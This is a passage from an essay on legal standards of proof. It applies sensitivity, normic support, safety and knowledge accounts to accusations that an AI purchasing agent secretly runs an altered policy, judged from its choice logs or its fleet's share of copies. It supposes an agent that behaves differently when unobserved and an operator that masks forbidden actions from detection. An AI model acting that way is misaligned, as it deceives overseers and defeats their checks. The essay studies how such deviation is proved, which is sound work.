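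Melchior reaches the same result by dividing the proof into steps. The first step is to show that Sarah was in the stadium, and the security camera photographs of her are sensitive to whether she was. The second is to show that, given that she was there, she had not paid. The statistics are not sensitive to whether she paid, because they would have supported the accusation equally if she had bought a ticket. Melchior requires every relevant step to be sensitive, and says that relevance depends on context, such as what the two sides dispute.

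These replies deal with Joe and Sarah, but the original condition is still easy to meet. Suppose 90 of an operator's 100 copies run the altered policy, and the accused copy has made a single purchase, from supplier B. The fleet share gives odds of 9 to 1 that this copy runs the altered policy, and the purchase triples them to 27 to 1, or 96 percent. Suppose also that the accuser brings a charge only above 90 percent. If the copy had complied, it would have had a 90 percent chance of buying from another supplier. In that case the odds would have been 7 to 1, or 87.5 percent, and the accuser would not have brought a charge.

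The accusation is therefore sensitive, though most of the case against the copy still rests on the fleet share. With a civil threshold of 50 percent, it would be insensitive, because the accuser would also have brought the charge at 87.5 percent. It seems wrong that the same evidence should be better in this respect just because the accuser is stricter.

Melchior's idea that a proof fails if any of its steps is insensitive may help here. If the fleet share is a step in the proof, the proof fails. But an accuser in the Log Case may also rely on a group share, if the 10 percent prior comes from a survey of similar agents, and it would be odd if that made a good log inadequate as proof. The difference may be that a 10 percent prior favors compliance, so the log has to outweigh it, whereas a 90 percent share provides much of the support for the accusation.

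### What "had the agent complied" holds fixed

Pardo, in *Safety vs. sensitivity* (2018), argues that sensitivity matters little to the value of legal evidence and that a related condition, safety, matters more. In one of his examples, a defendant is charged with possessing at least 500 grams of a drug. A competent chemist, whose method overstates weights by up to a gram, measures over a kilogram. Pardo assumes that in the nearest world where the defendant is innocent, he has just under 500 grams. The chemist would still have reported at least 500 grams there, so the evidence is insensitive, although there is plainly nothing wrong with it.

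Enoch and Spectre answer that the closest possible world is not necessarily the one in which the weight differs least. If the drug comes in packets of 200 grams, the defendant might have had 400 grams. If the risk was worthwhile only for a kilogram, he might have had none. In either case, the chemist would not have reported 500 grams.

They are more willing to make concessions about an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. You drop a bag down a rubbish chute and soon afterwards believe that it has reached the basement. If it hadn't, it would have snagged on the way down, and you would still have believed that it had arrived. The belief is insensitive but seems perfectly good. Enoch and Spectre reply that they never claimed there were no exceptions, just as someone who says that smoking causes cancer doesn't claim that every smoker gets it.

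Accusations against agents raise the same question about which alternative to consider. If the operator had not installed the altered policy, it might have installed nothing, and there would be no log. Following Enoch and Spectre, we should suppose instead that the agent followed its claimed policy, met the same orders and prices, and was given the same test by the accuser. This alternative is more definite than the one a court usually has, because the claimed policy comes with exact probabilities.

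The agent's choices depended partly on random numbers, and we still haven't said whether the compliant agent would have drawn the same ones.

### The same random numbers

If the random draws were made afresh, an innocent agent checked once, after 100 choices, would have a 0.08 percent chance of being accused, which is the false-alarm rate. Whether it would have been accused with the draws the agent actually had may have a definite answer, because software turns random numbers into choices by a fixed rule.

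*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to do this for language models. It distinguishes the question of how a model behaves after someone changes it from the question of what a particular sentence would have been if the changed model had produced it from the same random numbers. A false-alarm rate concerns the first kind of question, and sensitivity concerns the second.

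To find out what a model would have done under another policy, researchers usually treat it as choosing each token (a word or piece of a word) by the Gumbel-Max trick. The software gives each option a score that reflects its probability, adds a separate random number to each score, and picks the option with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, which ensures that each option is picked with exactly its intended probability. Researchers then keep the same random numbers, change the scores to reflect the other policy, and see which option has the highest total.

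*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that chooses between A and B with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and picks A. If the probabilities had been 0.7 and 0.3, it would certainly have picked A again, because the change favours A. The same reasoning applies if the agent in the Log Case was on the alternative policy. Under the claimed policy, all 78 of its purchases from other suppliers would have stayed the same, because that policy makes those suppliers more likely to be chosen. Each of its 22 picks of B would have stayed the same with a probability of 0.10/0.30, or one third, compared with 10 percent if the choice were drawn afresh. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this method always raises the probability of the token the model produced.

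The compliant agent would therefore have picked B about seven times, and the chance that at least 21 of the 22 picks would have been B is about 1.4 in a billion. On this reading, the accusation is far more sensitive than it appears from the 0.08 percent figure.

However, that figure depends on how the software samples. Suppose there are seven other suppliers, all equally likely, and the software lists the options from most to least probable, gives each a stretch of the range from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, and draws one number per purchase. B comes first under the alternative policy and takes the numbers from 0 to 0.3. It comes last under the claimed policy and takes those from 0.9 to 1. With the same draws, none of the 22 purchases from B would have gone to B under the claimed policy, but about a seventh of the other 78 would have. The expected count is about 11, and the chance of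 at least 21 is about 0.26 percent. That is nearly two million times the earlier figure, even though the probabilities in both policies are unchanged.

We can remove this ambiguity by assuming the Gumbel-Max rule, but the answer is then right only if the agent's software actually uses that rule. An accuser who has only the log and the two policies can calculate the probability with fresh draws and should probably rely on that figure.

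If the random draws were recorded, there is no need to estimate what would have happened otherwise. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses stored random numbers to rewrite student work as if it had earned a different score, by changing the target score in the prompt and generating the text again with the same numbers. *CasualSynth* (2026) proves, for synthetic data, that re-running a model with the same stored numbers gives a unique counterfactual. The proof assumes that nobody has altered the stored numbers, and its result holds only for the model being used, which may not match reality.

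The world around an agent is harder to re-run. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) deals with a language-model agent that acts on an environment and then reports what happened. The agent's random numbers are known because its software generated them, but the researchers have to use a simulator to infer the environment's random numbers from how the environment behaved. A purchasing agent would pose the same problem if supplier B cut its price in response to losing orders, because the compliant agent would then have faced different choices.

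Even a definite answer may not be what an accuser needs. With the sorted list, roughly one in 400 deviating agents with this log would have been accused even if it had complied, because of the numbers it drew. The accusation against such an agent is true, and its insensitivity seems a poor reason to drop it. If the agent did comply, running the claimed policy on its recorded draws gives the same 22 picks and the same false accusation. But that match between the replay and the log is strong evidence that the agent complied, so whoever holds the draws can test the accusation directly.

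## Whether innocence would need a special explanation

Smith objected to sensitivity because a court can't tell from its evidence whether a verdict is sensitive. He instead proposes a condition that depends only on the evidence. A court should consider whether, given everything it has heard, the accused could be innocent without some special explanation.

### What counts as normal

The idea starts from a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, who wrote in 1990 that winning a lottery with a particular ticket is improbable but "would not be abnormal in some intuitive sense". Some ticket has to win, and if yours does, there is nothing more to explain. Smith contrasts this with seeing what looks like a sheep in a meadow. If there is no sheep, something must have gone wrong. You might be looking at a dog in disguise, or hallucinating.

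In Smith's terms, evidence normically supports a claim if it would be less normal, in the sense of needing more explanation, for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. A witness who says that the bus was blue provides such support. If the bus was red, her false statement needs an explanation, such as that she lied, misjudged the colour or was misled by a logo. If the only evidence is that 90 percent of the town's buses are blue, the bus being red needs no such explanation, because one bus in ten is red.

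An outcome can be normal in this sense without being frequent. In *Justification, Normalcy and Evidential Probability*, Smith imagines that roadworks delay a man called Tim day after day. Tim is usually late, but in one sense he would normally be home by six, because something interferes each time he is late.

The same paper gives an example of something almost certain but not normal. You switch on a laptop that chooses its background colour with a random number, red for one value in a million and blue for the rest, and you walk away before the screen lights up. At another desk you see that a friend's screen is blue. The chance that you misperceived the colour is surely greater than one in a million. Yet Smith thinks that you may believe your friend's screen is blue, but only that yours very probably is. The random number that gives red would need no more explanation than any other. A claim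 can therefore have any probability short (perhaps) of certainty and still lack normic support.

Smith cares about this because people who are wrong despite having normic support have an excuse, such as a lie or a trick of the light, while people who are wrong because they relied on the odds can blame only their own way of forming beliefs. This gives individual believers a reason to want normic support, but Smith concedes that he hasn't shown why a legal system should share that reason.

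Smith proposes that a court should find against someone only if the evidence as a whole gives normic support to the claim against them. The court could also keep its usual probability threshold, so the condition would never make a verdict against someone easier to obtain. The threshold is still useful because a claim can have normic support without being very probable. For example, an eyewitness's account can provide normic support, but so many things can distort such an account that one of them may well have done so, even if nobody has identified which.

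### Matches by sheer chance

Smith, in *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, restates the condition in terms of doubt. If a man is found leaving a shopping centre with unpaid goods in his bag, anyone who doubts his guilt has to explain how they got there, for example that somebody planted them or that they fell in when he bumped into a shelf. If 99 of 100 prisoners attacked a guard and one of the 100 is on trial, a doubter needs no such explanation, because the defendant may simply be the one who did not take part. Smith calls this second kind of doubt passive and holds that it is always reasonable.

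A DNA cold hit leaves room for passive doubt. An innocent person's match may have a special explanation, such as a contaminated sample or a laboratory mix-up. But two people may also just happen to share a profile, and Smith says this needs no special explanation. A cold hit therefore can't justify a conviction by itself, though it can contribute to one if, say, the suspect then lies to the police about where he was.

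A DNA match alone would fail Smith's test however small the chance of a random match. In Toomes, the Tennessee case that allowed a conviction on DNA alone, the estimated chance was between one in 5 billion and one in 185 billion. Smith points out that others also distrust such convictions. In 1992 the US National Research Council recommended using cold hits only to identify suspects, but it dropped the recommendation in its second report four years later.

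### A compliant agent's unlucky run

The Log Case seems to fail for the same reason. The log normically supports the claim that the agent picked supplier B 22 times, since a false record would have to be explained by a fault or forgery. But if the agent was compliant, its software drew random numbers and 22 of them happened to select B, which requires no malfunction or lie. The Fleet Case fails too, because the accused copy may be one of the nine unaltered ones. Normic support therefore doesn't distinguish between the two accusations, although Thomson's causal test and sensitivity both do.

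In the Log Case, Smith's definition may even favour the agent. An agent normally runs the policy that its operator says it runs, and if this one didn't, we would want an explanation, such as a faulty update or tampering. If the agent did comply, chance alone would explain its 22 picks of B. The log might then normically support compliance, even though compliance has a probability of only 9 percent. Tim's late arrivals show that what is normal can differ from what is probable in this way. The probability threshold would stop anyone from treating compliance as proved, but it is strange to count the log in the agent's favour when the log is 96 times as probable under the alternative policy.

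If no single draw needs an explanation, and every sequence of draws is on a par with every other, then more data would not help the accuser. Suppose the log covers 1,000 choices, with 220 picks of B. The likelihood ratio is then about 7 × 10^19, and a compliant agent would pick B that often in only about one in 10^28 logs. On those premises, even this log needs no explanation. That is very hard to accept, because nobody running a purchasing department would attribute such a log to luck.

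Smith's weaker notion of approximate normic support might help. Evidence gives a claim this support if there would very probably be some special explanation were the claim false. Smith stands by his original condition, but he thinks a cold hit arguably meets the weaker one, because laboratory errors and the like are far more common than random matches. The prison yard evidence does not meet even the weaker condition.

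A long log can also meet this condition. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that a logging fault would give a compliant agent's log exactly the count we see. For 22 picks in 100 choices, chance alone would produce that count about once in 5,000 logs, so if the agent is innocent, chance is about 200 times more likely than a fault to have produced it. For 55 picks in 250 choices, a fault is about 85 times more likely than chance, so if that agent is innocent, its count very probably has an explanation other than chance.

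This gives some weight to the length of a log, but, oddly, the longer log passes only because it might be faulty. If the logging were perfect and everyone were certain of the claimed policy, chance would be the only explanation for the log if the agent were innocent, and no log would pass, however long.

A different problem arises when the picks form a suspicious pattern. Suppose the log again has 22 picks of B in 100 choices, but they fall on exactly the 22 orders that staff were not due to review. A compliant agent's picks are no more likely to fall on these 22 orders than on any other 22, and there are about 7 × 10^21 ways to choose 22 orders out of 100. The likelihood ratio is still 96, because neither of the two policies takes reviews into account. But a third policy, "buy from B whenever nobody will check", would produce this log every time.

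In Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*, the title characters watch 92 coin throws in a row land heads. Smith defends Guildenstern's suggestion that this is not surprising and needs no explanation in *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* (2017). He is more cautious in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, where he says that no theory gives an obvious answer about what we may believe when outcomes are this striking.

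The patterned log is as probable under the claimed policy as any other particular sequence with 22 picks, but it stands out because a simple rival policy would make it vastly more probable. That is an excellent reason to look for an explanation, and a likelihood ratio measures this kind of reason, provided that the accuser didn't invent the rival policy to fit the log. The review schedule, at least, existed beforehand. But the log still doesn't need an explanation in Smith's sense, because a compliant agent could have produced it without anything going wrong. If the log is good grounds for an accusation anyway, then an accusation can have good grounds without normic support.

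### Fingerprints and faces

Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, argues that if the possibility of a chance match disqualifies cold hits, it also disqualifies almost all the other evidence that courts rely on. Nobody has shown that fingerprints are unique, so an innocent person might share the culprit's by coincidence. An eyewitness might have seen somebody who looks just like the defendant. Witnesses rely on features that are less distinctive than a DNA profile, so a face can hardly be distinctive enough if the profile isn't.

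Di Bello considers two ways to repair the account. One is to ask who would owe the defendant an explanation. An eyewitness who says "that's the man" would owe one if she were wrong, whereas an expert who reports only that two profiles match would not. Di Bello doubts this version because the witness's bolder claim doesn't rest on better evidence.

Di Bello prefers to make normic support relative to what the court has learned about the evidence. Before anyone has examined a DNA match, an innocent person's match would typically call for an explanation such as framing or laboratory error, so the match provides normic support. If cross-examination then ruled out every source of error except coincidence, an innocent person's match would no longer need explaining, and the DNA evidence would lose its normic support by surviving scrutiny. For the same reason, the perfect log does not provide normic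 support.

Di Bello answers by counting coincidence as an explanation. In the DNA case, saying that the defendant and the culprit share a profile, and that the test can't tell them apart, is more informative than saying that the defendant is innocent. In the bus case, saying that a red bus happened to cause the accident only repeats that it wasn't a blue one. Cross-examination can therefore test the explanation in the DNA case, but there is nothing to test in the bus case.

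On this version, the Log Case would probably pass and the Fleet Case would still fail. In the Log Case, "the agent complied, but drew an unusual run of random numbers" explains how an innocent agent came to leave this log, and an investigator with the recorded draws could check it. In the Fleet Case, "this copy is one of the nine" only repeats that the copy is innocent. This result is more plausible than the one Smith's own version gives, but it requires giving up his claim that chance matches need no explanation.

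Smith accepts part of the objection. He agrees that a fingerprint match from a database search is no better than a DNA cold hit, and cites the case of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer whom the authorities held for two weeks in 2004 after FBI examiners matched his print to one on a bag connected with the Madrid train bombings. He also agrees that a court shouldn't convict somebody merely for fitting a description, as in Collins.

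But Smith denies that all eyewitnesses work by matching features. Suppose a woman was having dinner with her brother when he assaulted another diner. She knows him as her brother, not by traits that a stranger might share. If he is innocent, she must be lying or deluded, or an impostor took his place. An eyewitness who doesn't know the defendant but simply recognizes him is a harder case. Smith treats her word as testimony, which normically supports what it asserts until somebody discredits it. It stops providing that support if cross-examination reveals that she relied only on traits that a random member of the public could share.

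This reply means that most eyewitness testimony still provides normic support, but also that a witness's testimony can provide more support if she can't say what she relied on. Similarly, an analyst's testimony that the agent in the Log Case deviated provides normic support until she admits that she relied only on the count. It then provides no more support than the count does. So Smith's account doesn't justify the change of verdicts in Wells's tire-track case.

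### The student at the bullfight

Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, objects that bare statistics sometimes provide normic support. Climate change threatens 98 percent of insect species but not the bark beetle, and we want to know why the beetle is an exception. If somebody picked a species at random and got the bark beetle, that choice would need no explanation. Blome-Tillmann therefore suspects that Smith's account works for the rodeo only because the organizers pick their defendant at random.

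In his counterexample, no one is chosen at random. The organizers of a bullfight, who issued no tickets, count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 300 paid. In leaflets found in the arena, anonymous opponents of bullfighting claim responsibility for the gatecrashing. Photographs show that Luis, a 22-year-old student of political science, was there. Surveys show that 86 percent of people aged 20 to 25 disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83 percent of people with a background in the social sciences or humanities. The organizers sue Luis because of these figures.

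Luis's presence makes sense if he climbed in to protest, but if he paid, we want to know why he was there. Perhaps his family goes every week, his sister was one of the bullfighters, or he was researching a term paper. His innocence therefore needs more explanation than his guilt, so the evidence normically supports the claim that he gatecrashed. That claim is also more probable than not, so it meets Smith's standard for a civil case. Yet it seems just as wrong to find against Luis as against a randomly chosen spectator.

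Blome-Tillmann also considers changing the definition so that the accusation has to explain the evidence. Luis's gatecrashing doesn't explain the survey figures, so the new definition gives the right answer about him. But it gives the wrong answer when a police officer sees somebody climb the fence, because the evidence also includes the fact that the organizers issued no tickets, and the climbing doesn't explain that. If the accusation has to explain only some of the evidence, the case against Hannah meets the requirement, because she started the gatecrashing and so explains the count, though the court doesn't know this.

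In *Legal Standards of Proof*, Silva (2025) credits a referee with one reply, that Luis had some reason for being there whether or not he paid. The reason would be harder to discover if he paid, but that doesn't mean his presence would need more explanation. The survey figures are also less striking than they sound, since fourteen percent of people his age don't disapprove of bullfighting and it isn't obviously abnormal to belong to a minority of that size.

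A similar case could arise in a fleet of agents. Suppose the operator sent the altered policy to all 100 copies, and such installations succeed 91 percent of the time. If the accused copy still runs the old policy, something must have gone wrong with its installation, so the evidence gives the accusation normic support even though the copy has no log. Now suppose the accuser learns that exactly nine of the installations failed. Those nine failures need explaining whichever copies they affected, so this copy's being one of them would need no further explanation. The normic support disappears, although the probability is still 91 percent and the accuser has learned only that failures were as common as expected. It is hard to see why this should make the charge less fair.

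Silva thinks the referee's reply may work against the original example, and offers a stronger one. In it, Luis belongs to a family that has sent somebody to protest at almost every bullfight for 15 years. Security staff know all their faces and almost always turn them away, after which they usually climb in. Photographs found nine months later show Luis in the seats, but he has no history of protest himself. If he paid, there would have to be an explanation of how he got past security, perhaps a bribe or an unusually good disguise. The evidence therefore gives normic support to the claim that he didn't pay, but Silva thinks it is wrong to hold Luis liable because of what his relatives do.

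Silva's repair is to accept normic support only when it comes from knowing what a particular person or thing is disposed to do when functioning properly. If you know that your mother intends to lock her car and almost always does, you may conclude that she locked it today, and if she didn't, there is probably a reason, such as being in a hurry. Her record is also a statistic, but it is about her, whereas we know at most that Luis was likely to grow up to be a protester. Eyewitnesses meet Silva's condition because people have a capacity to see what is in front of them, and a mistake means that this capacity has failed.

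The repair handles both versions of Luis, though the second may not show what Silva wants it to. If it is wrong to hold people liable for their relatives' conduct, the reason may be a moral rule about which evidence to use rather than a weakness in the evidence. Silva discusses a similar case, in which a watch disappears from a shop whose only customers were a habitual shoplifter and an honest woman. The evidence of the shoplifter's character meets his condition, and he leaves it to the court to decide whether to admit it under the rules on admissibility.

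The repair doesn't help the accuser in the Log Case. Silva's condition starts from knowledge of what the agent is disposed to do, but the accuser is still trying to establish that the agent is disposed to favour B. Silva also points out that a fair lottery hasn't malfunctioned when it produces an improbable winner. Likewise, a compliant agent hasn't malfunctioned when it picks B 22 times.

### Actions the policy rules out

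Suppose the claimed policy never buys from B, but the log shows one purchase from B. No run of random numbers could have led a compliant agent to make that purchase. If the agent complied, then the log is wrong or somebody has misdescribed the policy, and either error would need explaining. The accusation therefore has normic support after a single action.

An accusation with normic support need not be any more probable than the accusation in the Log Case, which had none. Suppose an altered agent would certainly leave a particular log entry, a compliant agent has a 1 percent chance of leaving one by mistake, and the prior probability of deviation is again 10 percent. If the entry is found, the probability of deviation is about 92 percent, almost the same as in the Log Case. With a prior of 1 percent, it would be only about 50 percent, so the accuser still has to meet the probability threshold.

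"Never" has to mean that the policy excludes the action, which is stricter than giving it zero probability. Smith notes that if our evidence places the speed of light within an interval and favours no part of it, each exact value has zero probability, yet one of them is correct. Likewise, if an agent draws its bid from a continuous range, each exact bid has zero probability, but the agent has to make one of them, and no bid within the range needs a special explanation.

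The difference between never and almost never then matters far too much. If the claimed policy buys from B once in a billion orders, a purchase from B might be chance, so it no longer normically supports a charge of deviation. A language model typically gives every possible next word some probability unless the surrounding software removes it, so an action the operator regards as forbidden may be extremely unlikely rather than impossible. An operator could even protect its agents from accusation by adding a one-in-a-billion chance of every forbidden action to the claimed policy. Compliant agents would behave almost exactly as before, but no log of their choices could normically support a charge of deviation. Approximate normic support would prevent this, because a mistaken entry in the log would be far more likely than a one-in-a-billion purchase.

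## Knowledge, safety from error and relevant alternatives

An error can be very improbable and still be easy to make. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard used this idea in 2018 to explain what bare statistical evidence lacks. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the believer formed it, and Pritchard holds that a court should find against someone only if its finding is safe. We test safety by considering only what could easily have happened, whereas we test sensitivity by supposing that the accused is innocent, however far-fetched that is.

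### Errors that could easily happen

Pritchard measures how easily something could have happened by how much of the actual world would have to change. A losing lottery ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently, so the belief that it lost is unsafe if it rests on the odds alone. The belief in Blue Bus is unsafe for the same reason, since very little would have to change for another company's bus to have been on that street. Pritchard thinks more would have to change for a witness to be mistaken. His example, which Fratantonio quotes, is a rival company that paints one of its buses blue to make trouble.

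Most witnesses make simpler mistakes. Enoch and Spectre point out that if a witness is right 70 percent of the time, there are close worlds in which the court believes her and she is mistaken. A safety requirement therefore seems to exclude her testimony as well as the market-share evidence. Like sensitivity, it also excludes every blameless mistake, because a false finding is never safe.

Courts would also struggle to apply the safety requirement. Fratantonio imagines a sincere witness, Hally, who is prone to colour hallucinations, though neither she nor the court knows it. Her testimony is unsafe, but the court cannot tell. If a "close" possibility is instead whatever strikes people as close, the standard depends on their biases. A judge who has just seen a film with an Italian actor as the villain might find it easy to imagine that an Italian witness is lying.

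Pardo thinks that something like safety affects how much a piece of evidence is worth, but he doesn't make it a requirement of proof. If a witness would have picked out any photograph the police showed him, his identification is worth little even when it is correct. Pardo also distinguishes safety from the likelihood ratio, because an improbable error may still be one that could easily happen.

A compliant agent's unlucky log may be an error of this kind. In 100 choices, a compliant agent picks supplier B about ten times, so about a dozen more random draws have to select B to produce 22 picks. Each of these changes is no bigger than a lottery ball falling differently. If a jackpot that depends on six balls is an easy possibility, a log that depends on a dozen draws seems to be one too. A log with 220 picks in 1,000 choices would need about 120 extra draws to select B, which may be too many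 for the log to count as an easy possibility, but Pritchard's measure sets no cutoff.

The strict version of safety rules out many good logs. Ernest Sosa's looser version allows a belief to be false in some nearby worlds, so an accusation based on the log could be safe if errors are rare enough. But this version also accepts bare statistical evidence. Sosa thinks we may know that a lottery ticket lost. Similarly, if 999,999 of a million copies of an agent ran an altered policy, an accusation against any one of them would count as safe without a log.

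On the strict version, whether the accusation in the Fleet Case is safe depends on something the accuser doesn't know. If the operator chose the 91 copies by lot, the accused copy could easily have been one of the other nine, so the accusation is unsafe. Suppose instead that the operator altered every copy in one data centre, that the accused copy has always run there, and that the accuser was always going to charge this copy because its owner is rich. Then the accusation could not easily have been false, so it is safe, though the accuser's evidence is no better than before. Gardiner, in *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, also holds that some beliefs based on bare statistics are safe.

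### Knowing that the accused did it

Others require the court to know that the accused is guilty. Littlejohn's *Justified Belief and Just Conviction* defends a version of the rule that a jury should convict if and only if it knows this. Nobody can know from the numbers in Prisoners that a particular prisoner attacked the guard, just as nobody can know from the odds that a lottery ticket lost.

Littlejohn cares about this partly for moral reasons. He agrees with the legal philosopher Antony Duff that a guilty verdict is the institutional counterpart of a moral accusation, and he thinks nobody should make such an accusation without a justified belief in the person's guilt. He therefore rejects the expected-harm argument for convicting above a probability threshold. That argument treats every acquittal of a guilty person as a bad outcome, but Littlejohn replies that we can't say how good or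 bad a verdict is until we know whether the jury was in a position to blame the defendant.

Civil cases are awkward for this view, because a court can hardly know that a claim is true when it is only slightly more probable than not. According to Pardo, Sarah Moss's solution is that the court must know that the defendant is *probably* liable. Enoch and Spectre reply that a market share can provide that knowledge just as a witness can. In work on profiling, Moss suggests that we morally ought to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to a statistical generalization. Someone who keeps this possibility in mind and can't rule it out arguably lacks knowledge. Gardiner objects that this favours people who ignore the duty, since they never consider the exception and so may still count as knowing.

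A more familiar objection is that nobody can know something false, so on Moss's account an innocent person can never have been proven guilty, however strong the evidence was. According to a review in Jotwell, Moss largely concedes this and considers it a minor drawback. Littlejohn welcomes it, arguing that we owe reparation to people whom courts wrongly convicted, even if everyone followed the rules. He holds that the ideal is to punish only those we know to be guilty, but that what a court should do when it isn't sure that it knows depends on the risk of falling short of that ideal. Ho finds no convincing reason to require knowledge for a conviction, and develops an account that centres on belief.

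Pardo doesn't think the law requires knowledge either, but he thinks a good verdict, like knowledge, isn't true merely by accident. Suppose the police plant cocaine on a man who already has some that nobody finds, and a jury convicts him of possession. The verdict is true and the evidence seemed sufficient, but the jury was right only by coincidence. An accusation would have the same defect if someone forged a log to incriminate an agent that happened to run an altered policy.

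Littlejohn also has an example to show that knowledge of guilt doesn't depend only on the probability of guilt. A hundred prisoners each stand trial for the attack on the guard, and the prosecution has excellent evidence against every one of them, such as eyewitnesses, camera footage and taped confessions. After the convictions, an informant reveals that somebody framed exactly one of the hundred, but disappears before saying which. If the evidence was equally good in each trial, the probability that any given prisoner is guilty is now 99 percent, as in Prisoners. Yet Littlejohn thinks we can still know of many of the guilty prisoners that they are guilty.

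If Littlejohn is right, the certainty that one charge is false doesn't by itself undermine the others. The accuser in the Fleet Case still knows nothing about the accused copy, because there is no further evidence against it. In the Log Case, many people would hesitate to claim knowledge from 22 picks in 100 choices, but few would hesitate over 220 picks in 1,000. People ordinarily think they know that a die is loaded after enough throws, and an account that ruled out such knowledge would also threaten much of what scientists learn from random samples. But the knowledge account leaves open how long a log has to be to provide knowledge. If the log provides knowledge whenever the agent deviated, the accuser has a 91 percent chance of knowing in the Log Case and no chance in the Fleet Case.

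### Doubts that deserve an answer

Gardiner adapts a theory of knowledge on which you know something if your evidence rules out every relevant alternative, meaning every way of being wrong that you can't properly ignore. A father who tells his daughter that a zoo animal is a zebra must be able to distinguish it from an okapi, because zoos keep okapis. He can ordinarily ignore the possibility that it is a cleverly disguised mule.

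A higher standard of proof requires the evidence to address a wider range of doubts. In a civil case, the evidence must address the most common ways that kind of claim turns out to be false. For example, if a builder's customer says she had an agreement with him, she may have misunderstood him, and a signed contract would normally answer that doubt. A criminal court would also have to consider whether she forged the signature, so it might need a notary's records too. Evidence rarely excludes a doubt completely, but it rules out the ordinary versions and leaves only those too far-fetched for the court to take seriously.

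The evidence in Blue Bus fails even the civil standard because the market share does not address the obvious possibility that the bus belonged to someone else. Fratantonio objects that the witness's testimony fails too, since it is compatible with her lying or misremembering, which are among the most ordinary errors. If we treated her evidence as the fact that the bus was blue, it would rule out both errors, but cross-examining her would then be pointless. Surviving cross-examination might partly address these doubts, but not if the court still expects her to be wrong three times in ten.

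For the log, at least four doubts seem ordinary enough to need an answer:

- **Chance.** The agent complied, but its random draws happened to favour B.
- **A misreported policy.** Compliant agents pick B more often than the claimed 10 percent.
- **A changed context.** B cut its prices, or moved up the page, after the operator measured the 10 percent.
- **A corrupted record.** The agent didn't make all the purchases in the log.

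The likelihood ratio of 96 bears only on chance, and calculating it requires assuming the answers to the other three. Chance is also the hardest to classify as relevant or irrelevant. In a lottery, Gardiner counts the possibility that your ticket won as relevant, however improbable it is. If every chance event were relevant, no log could prove that a stochastic agent deviated. But somebody has to win most lotteries, and nine copies in the Fleet Case are certainly unaltered, whereas there need not be any compliant agent that picked B 22 times. That difference could justify ignoring chance when the log is long and the accuser has tested only one agent. Once the accuser has tested thousands of agents, chance becomes an ordinary explanation for a log like the one in the Log Case.

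The accuser can test the second doubt by measuring the policy in trial runs of a copy known to be compliant. With 2,500 runs, the standard error of a 10 percent estimate falls to 0.6 percentage points, small enough to rule out a true figure of 15 percent. Smaller errors still matter, because a true figure of 11.2 percent would reduce the ratio from 96 to about 23. The third doubt requires a record of the prices and page layouts the agent encountered, and the supplier's own invoices could help with the fourth. This work might leave the probability of deviation at 91 percent, but the accusation would have a much better basis.

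Gardiner thinks that what is far-fetched depends largely on what people do. If police officers plant evidence even occasionally, the possibility that evidence was planted becomes a reasonable doubt in other trials, and prosecutors find it very hard to remove. Similarly, if an operator has edited some of its logs, an accuser can no longer assume that the rest are genuine.

In the Fleet Case, the obvious doubt is that the accused copy may be one of the nine. The accuser has no answer to this doubt, so the charge fails under every standard of proof.

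### Whether the law should care

*Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* accuses those who want courts to value knowledge for its own sake of "knowledge fetishism". If requiring knowledge makes verdicts more accurate, accuracy is a sufficient reason to require it. If it makes them less accurate, the law gets more cases wrong for the sake of a philosophical distinction. The paper compares this to teaching, where entertaining students may help them learn, but it isn't clear that a teacher should accept less learning to make a class more entertaining. The paper grants that courts should sometimes sacrifice accuracy, as when they exclude illegally obtained evidence to discourage the police from breaking the law, but denies that they should do so merely to gain knowledge.

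Littlejohn answers that it isn't fetishistic to care whether we are entitled to blame someone. Pardo suggests another possible exception. Some people would accept slightly less accuracy if it stopped jurors from disbelieving many witnesses because of their race or gender. That is a good reason to treat witnesses fairly, but it doesn't show that knowledge matters in itself. Littlejohn's answer is stronger, but it applies only where a finding expresses blame, so an operator who only wants to find and repair altered copies has little reason to give up accuracy for knowledge.

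Fratantonio doubts that the proof paradox can be explained by some epistemic quality other than probability. Such an explanation would have to show why a court should reject market-share evidence but accept a witness's testimony, fit the purposes of a trial, and give courts a rule they can follow. Fratantonio argues that safety doesn't provide such a rule if the closeness of possible worlds is objective, and fails one of the other two requirements if closeness depends on how things seem to people. Normic support and relevant alternatives don't easily explain why a court should accept the testimony, because everyone knows that witnesses lie and forget. Fratantonio suspects that the acceptance of testimony has more to do with social and moral values than with its epistemic quality.

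This argument assumes that a court should find the company liable on the word of a single witness who is 70 percent reliable. Someone who doubts that could keep a demanding epistemic standard and conclude that courts trust witnesses too easily. Scottish criminal courts already cannot convict on the word of one eyewitness alone. The argument is also weaker against someone who uses these ideas to criticize an accusation than against someone who uses them as a complete standard of proof.

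### Competing explanations

Pardo thinks much of this literature misdescribes trials. In American courts, each side offers an explanation of the events and the evidence, and in a civil case the better one wins. Often the judge only has to decide whether a reasonable jury could prefer the claimant's explanation. The judge considers how well each explanation fits the evidence and background knowledge, what evidence is missing, and whether there are plausible alternatives. Jurors may think of explanations that neither side has offered, but they don't have to. Pardo therefore objects that Moss and Gardiner both demand too much of whoever has the burden of proof. Criminal defendants sometimes have that burden, when they must prove certain defences to the civil standard.

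On this view, the paradox depends on two false assumptions: that the company's market share measures the strength of the evidence, and that the standard of proof is a probability above 50 percent. Without them, the Blue Bus case just has too little information to decide.

This account fits the Log Case well. An altered policy explains 22 picks of B better than luck does, so the accuser should win on the civil standard unless the operator has a better explanation, such as a new page layout. On the criminal standard, a plausible layout explanation could raise a reasonable doubt even if it were worse than the accuser's. The Fleet Case has no conduct to explain, and the total of 91 altered copies makes equal sense whether or not the accused copy is one of them.

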